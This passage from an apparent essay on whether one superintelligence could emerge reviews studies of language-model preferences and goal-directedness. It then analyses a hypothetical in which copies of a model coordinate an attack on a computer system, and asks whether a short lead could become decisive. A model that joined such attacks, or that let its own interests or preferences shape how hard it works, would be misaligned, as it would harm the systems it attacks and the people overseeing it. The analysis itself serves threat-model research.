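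The first ranking may still be informative. A person who thinks all lives are equal might lean one way if forced to choose, and a system that allocates ambulances cannot always answer "no preference". But a rate of ten lives to one poorly describes a model that treats the lives as equal whenever it can.

Wording can also matter when the choice stays the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Over more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad order of the outcomes held, but rankings within a subject varied considerably, and the median shift in exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. In a separate test, they ranked 15 countries by each model's answers to questions such as which country has cooler people, then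 compared the rankings between every pair of writing tasks. The rankings differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

The utility curve helps explain why the exchange rates are so unstable. If two countries' curves have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A shift of only 0.9a in that difference multiplies the rate by about 2.5, yet it may leave the order of the two countries unchanged. The order is therefore better evidence than the rate of what a model favours.

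Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances that depend on context, rather than one fixed system of values. Another possible reading is that a model writing a Reddit post chooses what a Reddit user would choose, much as a speechwriter drafts opinions she does not share. The team did not tell the models to play a character, but a writing task can imply one. On either reading, a model's answer to a question asked on its own does not reliably predict what the model will do in the middle of a task.

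Other tests found similar instability. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money language models would accept for an inconvenience. Prompting in a language other than English almost always raised the amount, sometimes about a hundredfold. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence when they studied models' actual choices as well as their stated preferences.

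Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not lead a model to act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models in much the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model ranked that outcome high in one version of the promise and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

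If the models' rankings of outcomes worked as incentives, the models should have written better for outcomes they preferred. Their work for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could have done better, because simply asking them to try hard produced the winning version 76.8% of the time. The purpose of the prize money did affect their work. When the money would fund something harmful, their work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

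Hume distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it, and the models' rankings seem to show a similar gap. A system can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking guiding its other behaviour. But the experiment tested only writing quality, and the harmful prizes did have an effect, so some values may guide some kinds of action.

These findings partly support Heylighen's view that such systems have many competing values and no single final goal. It is unclear how this will change as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, while Trhlik and colleagues found that, of their five models, the smallest was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sophisticated, was the most sensitive. None of these models was a superintelligence, and the two trends would lead to different expectations about one.

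### Goals as descriptions

All this research assumes there is a fact about what a system's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure this objectively. They start from a common definition, which says that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

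They raise several difficulties for this definition:

- If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants some behaves no differently from one that does not.
- A mouse that reaches the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Someone has to decide how finely to describe the goal before measuring it.
- If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Modelling these expectations about expectations soon takes too much computing.

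They argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter either, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

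The experiment with networks is weak evidence for such a general claim. A program may fail to read a goal from raw numbers even if another method could find it. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, had some success predicting a language model's utilities from its internal activity while it processed each outcome.

Their point about description is stronger, and it fits Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier proof that behaviour alone does not determine what an agent wants. But some descriptions are better than others. Before the test with the passable wall, "go right" and "reach the wall" fitted the CoinRun agent's movements equally well, while afterwards only "go right" did. More tests could rule out more descriptions, although they would never leave just one.

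If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the sceptic's first premise, which treats a final goal as something a system receives, is harder to state. Machines would be no less dangerous, though, because one that reliably disables its rivals does the same harm whether "it wants to win" is a fact about the machine or just the most useful description of it.

### Outside source, unchosen content

The goals of present systems, so far as they have any, come from outside in the sense relevant to the sceptical argument. The CoinRun agent acquired its tendency to move right from levels people had built and a reward they had chosen, not by reasoning.

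Language models are a less clear case because they learn facts and values from the same text. But that text contains many conflicting values, and knowing about them all does not determine which ones will guide an answer. That depends partly on further training and the wording of the task, both of which come from outside the model.

However, nobody chose the exact content of these goals. This hardly affects the premise, which is only about where goals come from. But it does affect the conclusion that there cannot be just one superintelligence, because the sceptic expects different makers to install different goals. Makers who cannot reliably install the goals they intend may accidentally produce systems with similar goals, or systems that conflict even though their makers wanted the same thing.

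There is some evidence that different models have similar values by accident. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew more capable, and suspect overlapping training data is the cause. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites work by Huang and colleagues that found nearly perfect agreement between models' stated values, though their behaviour often didn't match. Shared training text is a simpler explanation for this convergence than the one a moral realist might give, that capable minds are discovering the same moral facts, especially when the shared preferences include left-leaning views on American policy.

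Similar values would not necessarily make systems cooperate, since two models that each put their own wellbeing first would have opposed interests.

### Copies that act together or apart

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies share everything they learned in training, but each has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. Giving a model a different writing task is enough to change its choices, so copies with different tasks may well act differently.

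If 1,200 copies of a model could exchange messages but only 700 of them joined an attack on a computer system, the copies would not be acting as a single mind, even though they all came from the same training.

The split alone would not show how much the copies influenced one another. If each copy decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the number of participants would usually be between about 665 and 735. If the copies mostly followed one another, the number might be 700 on one occasion and 50 or 1,150 on the next. A single event with 700 participants would fit either case. The split also would not show that the other 500 copies had different goals, since a copy may stay out because it has another task or different information. To judge whether the copies formed a singleton, it would be more useful to know whether any copy or subgroup could have made the rest join or stopped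 them from joining.

### A lead that keeps changing hands

The developers of these systems have not settled into a lasting order. The lead in capability has changed hands several times in recent years.

This is good evidence against the idea that even a small lead quickly becomes permanent. So far rivals have kept catching up, by making their own discoveries, copying published ones or buying more computing power. But a change of lead doesn't show how far ahead the new leader is, and a company may have a stronger system that it has not released.

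A close race today also doesn't show how the race will end, because a lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster, as in the earlier example of two projects six months apart. If AI systems that do AI research sped up progress enough, a lead that has so far been too short to matter could become decisive.
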